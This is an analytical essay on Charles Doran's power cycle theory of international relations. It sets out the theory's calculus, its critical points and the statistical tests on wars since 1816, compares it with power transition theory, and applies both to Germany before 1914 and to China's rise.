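# Charles Doran's power cycle theory and AI-driven shifts in state power

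## The theory: shares of power, critical points and the road to war

Power cycle theory is a theory in international relations about why major wars break out when they do. It concerns relative power, meaning one state's share of the total capability of all the major powers, and the long path this share follows as the state rises, peaks and declines. According to the theory, major war becomes more likely when the path bends and a government used to one trend finds itself on another. Artificial intelligence is relevant because it may change how fast the United States and China grow, and therefore the paths of their shares.

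Charles Doran, the political scientist who devised power cycle theory, teaches international relations at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. He traces the theory to thought experiments from 1964. According to the Wilson Center's profile *Charles F. Doran*, the International Political Science Association devoted a special issue to it in 2003.

The first statistical study, Doran and Parsons's *War and the Cycle of Relative Power* (1980), traced nine major powers from 1816 to 1975 and found that they tended to start larger wars where their curves of relative power bent. *What is power cycle theory?*, the opening chapter of Doran's book *Systems in Crisis* (1991), presents the rise and fall of single states and the changing structure of the whole system as one process, which analysts can study starting from either the state or the system. Doran gives the most compact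 statement of the theory, and answers his critics, in *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* (2000), a chapter in the *Handbook of War Studies II*.

### Absolute and relative power

Absolute power is a state's total capability: the size of its economy, its wealth, population, armed forces and military spending. It has mostly risen over the centuries. Doran and Marcucci point out in *International political equilibrium in power cycle theory* (1990) that an ordinary middle power today has more of nearly everything than the strongest state of the 1600s had.

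Relative power follows a different course because it is a fraction: a state's capability divided by that of the whole great-power system. A state can therefore grow every year and still lose share, and the choice of which states to count matters a good deal. The notice for a talk Doran gave to US Air Force researchers, AFRL/AFOSR's *Chief Scientist Distinguished Lecture Series featuring Professor Charles Doran* (2024), lists those he currently counts as the United States, China, a "European complex", Russia and Japan, with India rising quickly at the edge. Doran accepts that national will and strategic skill are also part of power, but he thinks power comes largely from a state's resources, and his index measures those.

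Doran derives the shape of the power cycle from two principles. The first, which is close to a definition, is that a state's share of power rises while its absolute growth rate exceeds that of the whole system. The second is that even if every state's growth rate stays constant, a rising state's share climbs faster and faster only for a time. The climb then slows because the total to be shared is finite, and eventually the share peaks and falls.

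A line of calculus is enough to get most of this. Write *s* for a state's share, *g* for its growth rate, and *ḡ* for the average growth rate of all the states, each weighted by its share. A fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator, so:

*ds/dt = s × (g − ḡ)*

The share rises when *g* is above *ḡ* and falls when it is below, which is the first principle. The second holds even when every state's growth rate stays constant. The fast growers make up more and more of the total, so the weighted average *ḡ* rises and a rising state's margin over it shrinks. At first the state's growing size more than makes up for the smaller margin, and its rise speeds up. Later the growth in size no longer makes up for it, and the rise slows.

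A hypothetical system of three states shows the sequence (the arithmetic is this report's, not Doran's). State A starts with 30 percent of total capability, B with 69 percent and C with 1 percent. Their capabilities grow continuously at constant rates of 5 percent a year for A, 1 percent for B and 8 percent for C.

| Year | A's share (%) | B's share (%) | C's share (%) | Average growth rate (%) | Yearly change in A's share (points) |
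|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 | 2.27 | +0.82 |
| 15 | 43.2 | 54.5 | 2.3 | 2.89 | +0.91 |
| 21 | 48.6 | 48.3 | 3.0 | 3.16 | +0.90 |
| 40 | 63.5 | 29.5 | 7.0 | 4.03 | +0.61 |
| 65 | 71.2 | 12.2 | 16.7 | 5.01 | −0.01 |
| 80 | 68.4 | 6.4 | 25.1 | 5.50 | −0.34 |

A's share of total capability rises faster and faster until about year 15, when it reaches about 43 percent. A overtakes B near year 21 and keeps gaining share for more than four decades, though more and more slowly, until it peaks at about 71 percent near year 65. Its share peaks because of C, which began with 1 percent of the total. In year 65 A has about 25 times the capability it started with, and each year it still adds more than two and a half times as much as C does. Its share starts to fall anyway because C is growing faster in proportion to its size. Germany in the decade before 1914, Doran's main historical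 example, followed the same pattern.

The formula also limits the second principle. At constant growth rates, the fastest-growing state's share never peaks, and a share that is falling never starts to rise again. Without C, for example, A's share would keep rising toward 100 percent. The full cycle in Doran's diagrams therefore needs a faster-growing latecomer or a change in some state's growth rate. Doran does say that competition often comes from much smaller states that are growing faster, so this is more a condition on when the theory applies than an objection to it.

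### Critical points

A critical point is a point on the power cycle where the earlier trend reverses. There are four kinds. Two are turning points, where a state's share of power changes direction. At the low it stops falling and starts to rise, and at the peak it stops rising and starts to fall. The other two are inflection points, where the share keeps moving in the same direction but stops speeding up and begins to slow. The first occurs during the state's rise and the second during its decline. In the example, A passes its first inflection point in year 15 and its peak in year 65.

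Doran describes each critical point differently. At the low point, a new major power is consolidating its territory, and its neighbours feel threatened. He calls the first inflection point the "trauma of constrained ascendancy". The state is still rising, but its government discovers that it had expected too much. At the peak, the state's share of power starts to fall, for the first time in the experience of anyone in office. At the second inflection point, the share is still shrinking, but more slowly. Doran and Marcucci locate the danger in the tension between hope at the slowing losses and anxiety at the continuing decline. A state that then reaches another low point may be ceasing to be a major power.

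Critical points matter because of how leaders form expectations. In Doran's account, they extend the recent trend in a straight line. This is sensible, because the straight line is right most of the time and leaders would have no way to choose among the countless more complicated forecasts. On a graph, the forecast is the tangent to the power cycle, the straight line that touches the curve at the present moment and has the same slope there. As a rising state approaches its first inflection point, the tangent gets steeper every year, so the forecast of its future power keeps growing. After that point, the tangent begins to flatten. The slope (the first derivative) changes sign at a turning point, and the second derivative changes sign at an inflection point.

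In the three-state example, planners in A who drew the tangent in year 15 would expect A to hold 89 percent of the system's power by year 65 and all of it by year 77. A's actual share in year 65 is 71 percent, and it declines after that.

The same example shows where the argument is weakest. Doran and Marcucci say statesmen make their decisions for the short term, which they take to be roughly five to ten years. Ten years out, the line drawn in year 15 misses A's true share by about a sixth of one percentage point, surely less than the error in any measure of national power. Even after twenty years it is off by only 1.3 points. Doran concedes that the change at an inflection point is so gradual that it is almost invisible. He answers that the direction of expectations has still reversed, and that the error grows the further ahead a government looks, so the most far-sighted planners are the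 most surprised. That may be a good answer for governments that plan across generations, but it is a poor one for the rest, which makes the peak, where gains actually stop, a more believable source of shock than the inflection points.

Doran reports a related doubt that Charles Kupchan, another political scientist, raised in 1994. Kupchan argued that a policy elite can tell whether its country is rising or declining but not when it passes a turning point, and that it responds to short-term shifts in the balance of power. Doran replies that elites who had noticed a rise would hardly fail to notice its abrupt end. He also cites Henry Kissinger, who declared in 1963 that the age of the superpowers was coming to an end, a few years before the United States peaks in Doran's own data. One remark is weak evidence for a claim about how governments in general perceive their position.

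Doran thinks nobody can predict a critical point, and he cites economists' failure to predict turning points in business cycles. If governments could foresee critical points, they would adjust ahead of time, and Doran and Marcucci admit that the theory's explanation of past wars would then largely fail. Analysts can at most identify in advance the conditions under which keeping the peace will be harder.

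### From shock to war

Doran uses the concept of foreign policy role to explain how a mistaken forecast can lead to war. A state's role is the influence and responsibilities that other states accept it as having, so no government can simply award itself one. Role includes whether a state leads or follows, whether it protects others or depends on their protection, whether it lends or borrows, and whether other governments ask for its advice.

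Role changes more slowly than power, which creates a power-role gap. A rising state usually has more power than role, because the established states are slow to make room for it and sometimes its own government prefers to put off the burdens of a larger role. A declining state tends to have more role than its power can support, because its allies and clients do not want it to step back and its elites have become attached to what its power brought them. Such gaps can last for decades without much harm. A rising government that expects to be stronger in ten years has good reason to wait.

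At a critical point that reason disappears. The shock is the first of three processes by which Doran explains how a bend in the curve leads to a major war. The *Systems in Crisis* chapter on this shock, *Critical intervals on the power cycle*, describes the critical point as the moment when a government finds that its assumptions about role, status and security are wrong. Anxiety and overreaction follow, which Doran considers destabilising in themselves.

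The shock then exposes the power-role gaps. Doran and Marcucci work out how with a simple model of one state facing all the others. At the first inflection point, the state's leaders realise that the recognition they were waiting for may never come, and they demand it now. The other governments have seen the same slowdown and conclude that they don't have to concede as much. At the second inflection point, the others press a declining state to give up some of its role just when its leaders have begun to hope they can keep it. In both cases, the two sides had been adjusting to each other more or less in step, and now their expectations diverge. Doran and Marcucci do not offer the model as a forecasting tool, and it leaves out most of what happens in a crisis, but it explains why a slowdown might make a rising state more demanding and its rivals less generous at the same time.

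Doran calls the third process an "inversion of force expectations". In ordinary times a state can deter an attack without open threats, and a potential attacker sees little to gain from force. As positions harden, leaders on both sides come to accept a use of force they had ruled out, or even to think it necessary. Doran compares this to a market panic such as the crash of 1929, when buyers and sellers reversed their normal reactions. Each side's moves then provoke the other's. Frightened governments also look for allies, and Doran warns that these alliances can be badly conceived and worsen the underlying mismatch.

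Doran's example of a dispute over role is the origin of the Crimean War. Russia had long acted as protector of the Slavs in the Balkans. In 1852 Napoleon III of France claimed to be the protector of Latin Christians in the Ottoman Empire. Russia sought equal recognition, and when the Sultan refused, it broke off relations and occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, and war followed. On Doran's curves, Russia was then passing its second inflection point, and Austria, which failed to calm the quarrel, had peaked within the previous decade. So the challenge came from France, while the two states he places at critical points were the ones that had to respond to it. The diplomatic story makes sense without the curves. They add a reason why this quarrel, among the many of the period, escalated, but one case cannot establish that reason.

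Doran thinks the risk of war is greatest when several major states pass critical points at about the same time, which he and Marcucci call systems transformation. If only one state is in difficulty, the others may be steady enough to accommodate it. When many governments are revising their expectations at once, each has its own grievances to settle, and many postponed adjustments have to be made together. Each government is also trying to understand rivals whose aims are changing, and with enough rivals, decision-makers cannot keep up.

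One of Doran's illustrations is the wars of Louis XIV. In the mid-seventeenth century France passed its first inflection point while Sweden and Holland were discovering that they had peaked. Prussia was rising, and by the end of the century so was Britain. The pattern is suggestive, but Doran's curves for the years before 1815 rest on estimates, so it is hard to say with confidence that the critical points came when his theory requires.

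Doran does not think any of this makes war inevitable. Governments cannot stop the rise and decline of power, but they can adjust states' roles to match by passing influence and responsibilities from declining states to rising ones before a critical point arrives. He limits this to legitimate claims and calls for firm opposition to territorial aggression, whatever the aggressor's position on its power cycle.

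### Power transition theory

The best-known rival explanation is power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958. Organski pictured the international system as a hierarchy, with one dominant state at the top and the great, middle and small powers below it. The theory holds that major war is most likely when a challenger has roughly equaled the dominant state in capability (parity) and wants a different international order (dissatisfaction). A challenger content with the existing order may overtake the dominant state peacefully. *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, a later study in this tradition, treats parity as the opportunity to fight and military spending as a sign of willingness. It predicts that war between the contenders becomes much more likely when they are at parity and the challenger's extraordinary military buildup exceeds that of the dominant state.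 The study applies the same reasoning to both local hierarchies and the global one.

Scholars disagree about how much power cycle theory differs from Organski's power transition theory. Joshua Goldstein, in a text reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, places Doran and Parsons within Organski's framework and credits them with adding a cycle to it. Doran sees a much deeper difference. He regards a power transition, the moment when one state overtakes another, as only the crossing of two power curves, and argues that a sudden change in the direction of a state's own curve drives its government toward war. He also objects to explaining major war by studying a single pair of states, or dyad, because a state outside the pair may be the one that bends the curve. He expects a state that has passed a critical point to turn on whichever state is taking share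 from it, which need not be the strongest state or its nearest rival.

In the three-state example, power transition theory predicts danger between A and B around year 21. Power cycle theory predicts it for A in year 15, and then for A and C around year 65, when B hardly matters any more. But B also reaches its second inflection point in about year 21, so both theories predict danger then. This overlap is not a coincidence, because if only two states exist and each grows at a constant rate, both pass an inflection point at the moment one overtakes the other.

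Critical points and power transitions have sometimes nearly coincided. In Doran's data, Prussia passed its first inflection point in 1865 and overtook France in 1870, the year the two went to war. Doran argues that Prussia overtook France because it won the war, so the overtaking cannot have caused the war. Power transition theorists can reply that a challenger may attack shortly before it draws level, to speed up the transition. The Franco-Prussian War fits both theories fairly well, and telling them apart requires cases with a critical point or a transition but not both.

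## Statistical tests on wars since 1816

Much of the statistical work on power cycle theory uses the data that Doran and Parsons assembled for their 1980 study. They estimated the relative power of nine states (Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy, Russia and later the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and China) from 1815, or whenever the state became a major power, up to 1975. They then asked whether the wars these states started were larger when they began near a critical point.

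### The 1980 study

Joshua Goldstein describes the method in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* (1988). The measure of capability combined three indicators of size (iron and steel production, population and armed forces) with three of development (energy use, coal production and urbanisation), though a note to the curves reprinted in the same chapter mentions only five indicators. The war data came mainly from the Correlates of War project, a large catalogue of wars since 1816.

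Doran and Parsons fitted a smooth curve to each state's share and read the critical points off the curve. R², the proportion of the variation in the data that a curve reproduces, was 0.93 for Britain and 0.87 for France, but only 0.25 for one of the other curves. A critical point read off a curve that fits this poorly could easily be off by years.

The test covered 77 cases in which a major power started a war. Doran and Parsons compared the duration, intensity and magnitude of wars begun in critical periods with those of wars begun at other times. Wars begun in critical periods tended to be more extensive on all three measures. Because the test included only wars that broke out, it provides little evidence about how often wars began.

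The link between critical points and larger wars could have another explanation. *War and Peace* (Levy, 2017) describes a long trend in which wars between great powers became rarer and more severe, and critical points also bunched together late in the period. *Models of Measuring National Power* (Gholizadeh and Heshmatzadeh, 2020) summarizes the 1980 study as finding that states moved relatively little on their power cycles between 1815 and the end of the nineteenth century, when there was almost no extensive war. In the first half of the twentieth century, many states passed critical points and both world wars occurred. The theory predicts this pattern, but anything else that made twentieth-century wars bigger, such as industrial weapons, would also produce it. The comparison uses what Goldstein calls "simple statistical groupings", which cannot separate these causes.

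The most surprising result was that inflection points were more dangerous than turning points. Most of the extensive wars began away from the top of a state's curve, contrary to what Doran and Parsons describe as the popular view. Doran and Marcucci suggest that inflection points may be so dangerous partly because they are subtle. The result is awkward for the theory because its account of shocked expectations is least convincing at inflection points.

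A simpler explanation would be that rapid shifts in power cause wars, whatever leaders had been expecting. A state's share of power rises fastest at the first inflection point, falls fastest at the second, and hardly changes at a peak, so wars would cluster around inflection points and not around peaks. Doran cites later studies by Anderson and McKeown (1987) and Schampel (1993), which looked at the speed of change as a cause, as support for power cycle theory. They might equally support a theory in which speed matters and the reversal of the trend doesn't.

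### Disputes over the dates

Goldstein was "somewhat skeptical" of the 1980 results because parts of the method seemed ad hoc, and noted the familiar difficulty of fitting long cycles to short runs of data. For example, the original curves put France's peak in 1815 and Britain's low in 1975, the first and last years of the data. Doran later explained that the procedure had forced both critical points to fall within that period.

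Doran recalculated the critical points in 1989 with a better technique. He removed that constraint and added a peak for Italy and two lows for Germany. A new estimate of Russia's share in the eighteenth century changed the Russian dates, and new indicators for the years after 1950 moved the American peak and removed the second American inflection point.

The Dutch political scientists Houweling and Siccama examined the effect of these changes in *Power Transitions and Critical Points as Predictors of Great Power War* (1991). They found that the new dates strengthened the association between critical points and war, but questioned whether the dates were reliable. Doran replied that 9 of the 12 disputed points had not really changed: two were identical, five had moved by no more than two years and two by no more than seven. The other three were for Russia and the United States, for which the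 data were new. He added that two points fell in a different period only because of where Houweling and Siccama had drawn the boundaries between periods.

Both sides can be right. The dates moved only a little, but that was enough to alter the result, which is a reason for caution about any single estimate. Doran also revised the dates when the timing of the wars was already known. Nothing suggests that he chose them to fit, but predictions made before the outcome was known would be stronger evidence.

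The data for Russia, for example, at first suggested an inflection point in 1821, which Doran now regards as false, a temporary fluctuation in the trend. He observes that Russia started several wars in the following decade and suggests that a merely suspected critical point may also lead to war. If both true and false critical points count in the theory's favour, it is hard to see what evidence about dates could count against it.

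### Critical points against power transitions

In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Houweling and Siccama (1988) used Doran and Parsons's figures to retest the rival power transition theory, because they thought Organski and his co-author Jacek Kugler had tested it badly. They found a statistically significant link between one state overtaking another and war between the two. The link held for all the major powers, whereas Organski and Kugler had found it only among the leading contenders.

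Doran (1989), in *Systemic Disequilibrium, Foreign Policy Role, and the Power Cycle*, then compared the two explanations on the same data. He concluded that critical points predict major war whether or not a transition is under way, but that transitions predict war only when a critical point is present. Houweling and Siccama accepted the second claim in 1991. They disputed how much effect a critical point has by itself, because they found its link with war to be much stronger in dyads undergoing a transition. They held that a critical point is necessary for a major power's involvement in war, and that a critical point together with a transition in a dyad is sufficient for war in that dyad.

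A later article, Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, divides the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, most about twenty years long, and takes the three or four strongest states in each. This yields 36 pairs of states (dyads), with each pair counted once per period, and 11 of the 36 went to war.

| Condition during the period | Dyads | Dyads that fought | Percent that fought |
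|---|---|---|---|
| Power transition | 17 | 8 | 47 |
| No power transition | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| Critical point | 20 | 11 | 55 |
| No critical point | 16 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, critical points are more closely linked to war than transitions are, since all 11 dyads that fought had a critical point. If the dyads were independent, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 3,600 tries. But they are far from independent because, judging by the participants Houweling and Siccama list for each period, they come from only five wars: two dyads from the Crimean War, one from the Franco-Prussian War, three from each world war and two from the Korean War. If each war counts as a single event, the odds that all five would fall among the critical-point dyads by chance are roughly 1 in 24, which is respectable evidence but much weaker than the table first suggests.

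The "necessary" condition is also easy to meet. More than half of the dyads had a critical point in the period, so a war picked at random would probably have had one too. Finding no wars in 16 dyads also does not show that the risk was zero. Even if each dyad had a 17 percent risk of war, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 16 would have one.

The claim of sufficiency rests on even fewer cases. If it applies to these 36 dyads, the totals imply that all eight dyads with both a transition and a critical point fought, compared with only three of the 12 with a critical point alone. That difference is large, but eight out of eight would happen more than one time in twenty even if the true risk of war were 70 percent, and several of the eight must come from the same wars. "Necessary" and "sufficient" describe what happened in a small set of cases. A government can't conclude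 from them that war is certain the next time both conditions are present, or that it is ruled out without a critical point.

The sufficiency claim may fail, depending on when American power peaked. Houweling and Siccama list the United States as involved in a transition between 1966 and 1975 without fighting another top power. Doran places the American peak at around 1965 to 1970. The claim holds if the peak came in 1965, which belongs to the previous period, but a peak in 1966 or later would mean that the United States passed a critical point and went through a transition in the same period without such a war.

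Doran found a similar sensitivity elsewhere in the Dutch work. One of its tests counts individual states in each period to see whether those involved in transitions fought anyone. Doran argued that the Soviet Union of 1946 to 1965 was in the wrong cell. Moving that one case lowers the measure of association from 0.75 to 0.66, where the maximum is 1. He also admitted a counting error of his own in the 1989 study.

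Houweling and Siccama call their design "rather primitive". They had no theoretical reason to use twenty-year periods, and a war might come sooner or later than such a window allows. Within a window, the war can also come before the change that is supposed to explain it, as Doran thinks happened with Prussia and France in 1870. They also point out that a transition is meant to identify which two states will fight, while a critical point is meant to predict only that a state will fight somebody, which is easier to get right.

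They offer their own explanation of why some wars become world wars, the question Doran and Parsons began with. They argue that a transition starts a fight between two states, which spreads when power is so evenly distributed that no state is strong enough to stop it. In Doran and Parsons's data, Britain's share of power was lower in 1914 and 1939 than at any earlier time since 1816. The explanation is plausible for both world wars, but it rests on the same two events as the other explanations.

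### Disputes and crises short of war

Because major wars are rare, researchers can also study the confrontations that might have led to them. In *Power Cycles, Risk Propensity, and Great-Power Deterrence*, Tessman and Chan (2004) examined deterrence encounters among nine major states from 1816 to 1995. In these encounters, one state threatens another and the defender tries to make it back down. They based their expectations on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. States at critical points were more inclined to start such confrontations and to escalate them to war. This tendency was weaker in democracies than in authoritarian states.

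Tessman's *Critical Periods and Regime Type* (2005) examined the difference between regimes further. Both democratic and nondemocratic major powers were more likely to start or join conflicts in critical periods, but the increase was statistically significant only for nondemocracies. Tessman attributes most of any immunity democracies have to the structure of their government. The result does not show that democracies are immune. Their increase may have fallen short of significance because it was small or because there were too few cases to detect it, as few major powers were democracies for much of the nineteenth century.

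Other researchers have had less consistent results. In 2000 Doran cited work by Lui Hebron and Patrick James as support for extending his theory to disputes and crises. Hebron, James and Rudy (2007) later tested both power cycle theory and power transition theory on militarised disputes and foreign policy crises from 1816 to 1991 in *Testing Dynamic Theories of Conflict*, with mixed results for both. In *Forecasting the Storm*, Kissane (2008) revised the method of finding critical points and reported a strong positive correlation with conflict. Gholizadeh and Heshmatzadeh describe a 2009 study by Jacob Heim in which the link between critical periods and severe, prolonged wars held for six of nine major powers, but not for Britain, Russia or China.

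Gholizadeh and Heshmatzadeh's test extends the data to 2012, and they too find war between major powers more likely in critical periods. They changed some of the usual indicators because they think these no longer reflect how power is distributed. Steel and coal output were reasonable signs of a state's strength in 1900 but are much poorer ones now. However, the dates of critical points depend on the indicators, as the changes to the American curve showed, so every revision reopens the dispute about dating.

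On balance, the later studies support the theory, but they draw on the same few states and the same two centuries, so they do not confirm it independently.

### The record since 1945

The years since the Second World War are the hardest part of the record for either theory to explain. Levy finds no great-power war in that time, which makes it the longest such peace in five hundred years. Houweling and Siccama cite a count from Levy's earlier work of 64 wars with great powers on both sides between 1495 and 1975, or about one every seven or eight years. In their own analysis, they treat Korea as a war between major powers because China fought the United States and Britain, but even so, such wars have been very rare since 1945.

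Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but Organski held that they do nothing to deter war. Although Houweling and Siccama defend his theory on other points, they use nuclear weapons to explain its failures. In six cases, a leading state was involved in a transition and did not fight. Three of these are the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975, when nuclear deterrence governed relations among them.

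Doran (1991) argues in *Systems change since 1945* that critical points after 1945 did produce tension and even major war, but that international crisis management and domestic limits on the use of force dampened the effects, especially from the 1960s. In his account, passing a critical point only makes war more likely, and strain may lead only to lesser confrontations. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test on recent history, because a peaceful outcome can always count as strain that governments contained.

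The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 sharply reduced one major power's share of capabilities and raised the shares of the others. No war between major powers followed, but one such case does not refute a theory about probabilities. Statistical tests cannot show whether nuclear weapons, better diplomacy or luck prevented war, because nuclear weapons have been present throughout the period since 1945 and it contains few critical points. A test that pools the years before and after 1945 estimates an average risk across two very different eras. If nuclear weapons have weakened the link between critical points and war, that average overstates the danger today.

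## Two cases: Germany before 1914 and the rise of China

Doran rests most of his argument on Imperial Germany. Its economy was still growing fast in 1914, but he calculates that its share of great-power capability had peaked about ten years earlier. Power transition theorists look at the same years and see Germany overtaking Britain. Nobody knows yet where China's curve will bend, so analysts have to apply the theory to it without hindsight.

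### Germany's peak

In the late nineteenth century Germany overtook Britain economically, and Russia was about a tenth of Germany's size on most indicators. But Russia was industrialising from a low base and growing faster, and Doran thinks this was enough to halt Germany's rise in relative power. German leaders had enjoyed forty years of almost unbroken success and had been willing to wait for the influence they thought they deserved. In his account, they became warlike when they realised that waiting would no longer help.

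Doran counts nine critical points across seven major powers in the twenty years after 1885. Germany peaked, Russia reached its low point and the United States passed its first inflection point. Britain and France passed their second, and Austria-Hungary and Italy each passed two critical points on the way down. He doubts that many international systems could survive so much change so quickly. But this also makes the case weaker evidence about Germany in particular, because every major power had recently passed a critical point and the theory would fit a war started by any of them.

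Power transition theory attributes the First World War to Germany overtaking Britain. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022), a mathematical model of friendly and hostile relations among states, dates the overtaking to 1904. Germany's lead was still small in 1914, so the two countries had been near parity for a decade. Germany's share also peaks around 1904 in Doran's data, so the date of the war can't be used to choose between the two theories. Power transition theory also has trouble accounting for the United States, which Organski and Kugler treated as peripheral before 1940 despite its size.

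### Was Germany still rising?

Some historians deny that Germany had peaked. Paul Kennedy, whose 1984 argument Doran tries to answer, compared the great powers' output of steel, coal and other industrial goods. Germany was so far ahead of Russia, and added so much more each year, that Kennedy wondered why people before 1914 had overrated Russia so badly. He called Russia "a military colossus but an economic pygmy". A. J. P. Taylor also thought Germany's fears of Russia were exaggerated, and believed that a few more years of peace would have made Germany master of Europe. If they are right, there was no peak to cause a shock, and power cycle theory loses its best case.

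Doran replies that shares matter, and Kennedy was looking at absolute amounts. He recalculated Germany's share of steel production, including a version for Europe alone, and found that it peaked in the decade before the war even though German output was still growing. When he compared Germany with its rivals one at a time, he found that it was still gaining on Britain, but more slowly, and that its share relative to France and Russia had levelled off and begun to fall. He also found German peaks in data that stop before the war, so Germany's later defeat cannot have produced them.

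This answers the claim that Germany was obviously still pulling away from everyone, but it is less clear that Russia was responsible. Suppose that Britain had nine-tenths of Germany's capability and Russia one-tenth, and that France grew exactly as fast as Germany. Germany's share of the four-country total would then peak only if Russia's lead over Germany in growth rate were nine times Germany's lead over Britain. If Germany outgrew Britain by half a percentage point a year, Russia would have to outgrow Germany by four and a half points, which is possible but demanding. An index that also counts population and soldiers gives Russia much more weight and makes a German peak easier to find.

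Germany's peak also came too close to the war for the data to show whether it was a lasting turn or a pause. The figures behind Doran's critical points are five-year averages, which leaves only about two observations between the peak and the war, and later figures can't show what would have happened without the war.

Steel shares also don't show motive. The historian Hal Brands, writing in The American Interest in 2018, says Berlin was worried in July 1914 because Russia was close to finishing a railway network that would let it mobilise much faster, and France had changed its conscription law to raise more men. German planners feared that they would soon be unable to fight on two fronts. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, warned that a war would ruin most of Europe for decades, but pressed ahead anyway.

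This supports Doran in one important respect, because Germany's leaders acted out of fear about the future rather than confidence. Taylor himself later concluded that wars come more from apprehension than from a desire for conquest. But railways and conscription laws are specific military threats that take effect by a known date, and a general staff could have reached the same conclusion from them while Germany's share of steel was still rising. Kupchan's view that elites respond to short-term shifts in the balance of power explains July 1914 at least as well as a turn in a long-run curve does.

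The choice of enemy is better evidence for power cycle theory. Doran holds that a state past a critical point attacks whoever is taking share from it, and he says that Germany attacked Russia first. Germany did declare war on Russia first, but its main offensive was against France. Since France was also gaining on Germany in steel, his rule still holds, but it identifies two possible targets instead of one. Germany's leaders accepted the risk that attacking France would bring Britain into the war, which fits poorly with a theory that the war was caused by the contest between Germany and Britain.

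### Yielding role: 1914 and 1938

As Germany rose, the other European powers formed alliances to hold it back and gave it little more say in international affairs. Doran thinks this was a mistake, because alliances cannot stop a rise that comes from economic growth. In his view, the established powers should have kept their own territory but conceded influence and standing on matters that were not vital to them. Because they didn't, Germany had a large power-role gap when its share of power peaked.

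In 1938 Britain and France made the opposite mistake. In Doran's reading, they gave way to Hitler partly to correct the wrongs done to Germany before 1914. But by 1938 Germany's ambitions far exceeded what its power could support, and Hitler was demanding other countries' territory. Firm opposition was the right response, regardless of what Germany had deserved thirty years earlier.

Doran points out that declining states, like rising ones, have a reason to put off such adjustments. They see little point in giving something up now if the rising state will only ask for more later.

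Governments would find this advice hard to follow. They would have to act before a critical point, which by Doran's own account nobody can foresee, so in practice they would have to adjust roles continually from early in a state's rise. They would also have to tell legitimate claims from illegitimate ones. Hitler's demands are easy to judge in hindsight, but it is harder to judge a rising state that wants a say in its neighbour's foreign policy. That state is asking for a role, but the neighbour may reasonably regard the request as aggression.

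### Two sets of advice about China

Kim and Gates (2015) observe in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that comparisons between today's China and the Germany of a century ago have become routine. In *El ascenso de China y las teorías verticales de relaciones internacionales*, Castro (2010) finds that the two theories imply different US policies toward China.

For power transition theory, Castro relies mainly on *Power Transitions*, a book of policy advice that Ronald Tammen and colleagues published in 2000. They want the United States to make China content with the existing international order before it catches up. They argue that private business would help, because a new class of entrepreneurs would press Beijing to preserve the order that had made them rich. They also recommend managing flashpoints carefully, especially Taiwan. If China remains dissatisfied, they think the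 United States should expand its alliance to include countries such as Russia and India, so that the combined bloc stays well ahead.

Castro is sceptical of all this. By 2010 China had produced many millionaires, yet the Communist Party still controlled its decisions, and a more open political system would give nationalists a voice as well as businesspeople. If Washington builds the alliance too early, it may create the hostile China the alliance was meant to contain, and if it waits too long, the alliance cannot prevent a conflict. The proposal also fits badly with Organski and Kugler's view that a country's power comes mainly from its own development and not from its allies.

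Castro uses power cycle theory to recommend shifting states' roles instead of their power. The established states would give China more prestige and a part in writing international rules, and would help settle its lesser disputes, such as those with Japan over islands and with India over their border. His model is Britain, which from the early twentieth century accepted a larger American role in the world and respected American predominance in the Western Hemisphere. That example also fits power transition theory, because the United States was a fairly satisfied challenger.

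The two sets of advice overlap. Castro also wants the United States to strengthen its position in Asia as a hedge, and both include drawing China into international institutions and keeping tensions over Taiwan low. They disagree on whether to build a broad coalition against China, and on whether the existing order should adapt to China or only China should adapt. Castro, whose article benefited from Doran's comments, thinks power cycle theory is right on both points.

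In 2009 the Obama administration set out to offer China a larger role. Castro quotes the analyst Thomas Wright, who wrote in 2010 that China had instead expanded its claims in the South China Sea and obstructed the Copenhagen climate talks. Castro suggests this may be a passing phase. Power cycle theory does expect a rising state to put off responsibilities, but it also expects the state to be patient about its claims, which China was not.

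### Forecasting China's curve

In 2009 Brock Tessman placed China before its first inflection point, because its growth rate was still increasing. Castro accepts this and expects China to be patient for now. The evidence includes Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide the country's capacities and bide its time. The historical parallel is Germany under Bismarck, which kept the peace for two decades after 1871 while its power grew.

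The growth rate did not keep increasing. According to the 2018 essay in The American Interest, Chinese growth had been broadly declining for at least a decade, so the slowdown had begun by about the time Tessman was writing. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, had been just as optimistic. In an interview that Castro quotes, Lee said China could grow at 8 to 10 percent a year for another 20 or 30 years before reaching a ceiling. This is the kind of straight-line forecast that Doran says leaders make. Official growth fell below 8 percent in 2012 and has lately been about 5 percent.

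Slower economic growth does not by itself mean that China has passed an inflection point. If China's share of the total doubles, its growth advantage over the average can fall by almost half and its share will still rise faster than before. To work out when the inflection point occurs, an analyst needs figures for all the major powers and has to decide what to count.

Kissane (2005), in *The southern North faces the northern South*, used the power cycle method to forecast that China would soon overtake the United States as the dominant power. More than twenty years later, China has overtaken the United States on some measures but not others, and few would call it the dominant power. The forecast extrapolates from past data, and according to the theory, such extrapolation fails at a critical point.

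Doran himself made a better forecast about Japan. In 2000 he warned against assuming that Japan would keep rising and replace the United States as leader, because a much smaller but faster-growing China could push Japan toward its peak, as Russia had done to Germany. China passed Japan as the world's second-largest economy in 2010. The forecast was good, but Japan's economy had already been stagnating for most of the 1990s when he made it.

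The same reasoning makes India worth watching today. If India grows faster than China from a smaller base, it could help bring about China's peak while remaining far weaker than either China or the United States. Doran's rule about targets would then point to conflict between China and India as well as between China and the United States. Power transition theory gives little reason to study India until it becomes a contender.

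### Has China peaked?

Agee, in *Peak China?* (2025), argues that China's relative power is at or near its peak. Its workforce is shrinking, local governments and state-owned companies are deep in debt, and the property market is in crisis. Political control has also discouraged investment in technology companies. The Strategist's *China, the US and the waxing and waning of power* argues instead that China's hard power is still catching up with that of the United States and will eventually exceed it.

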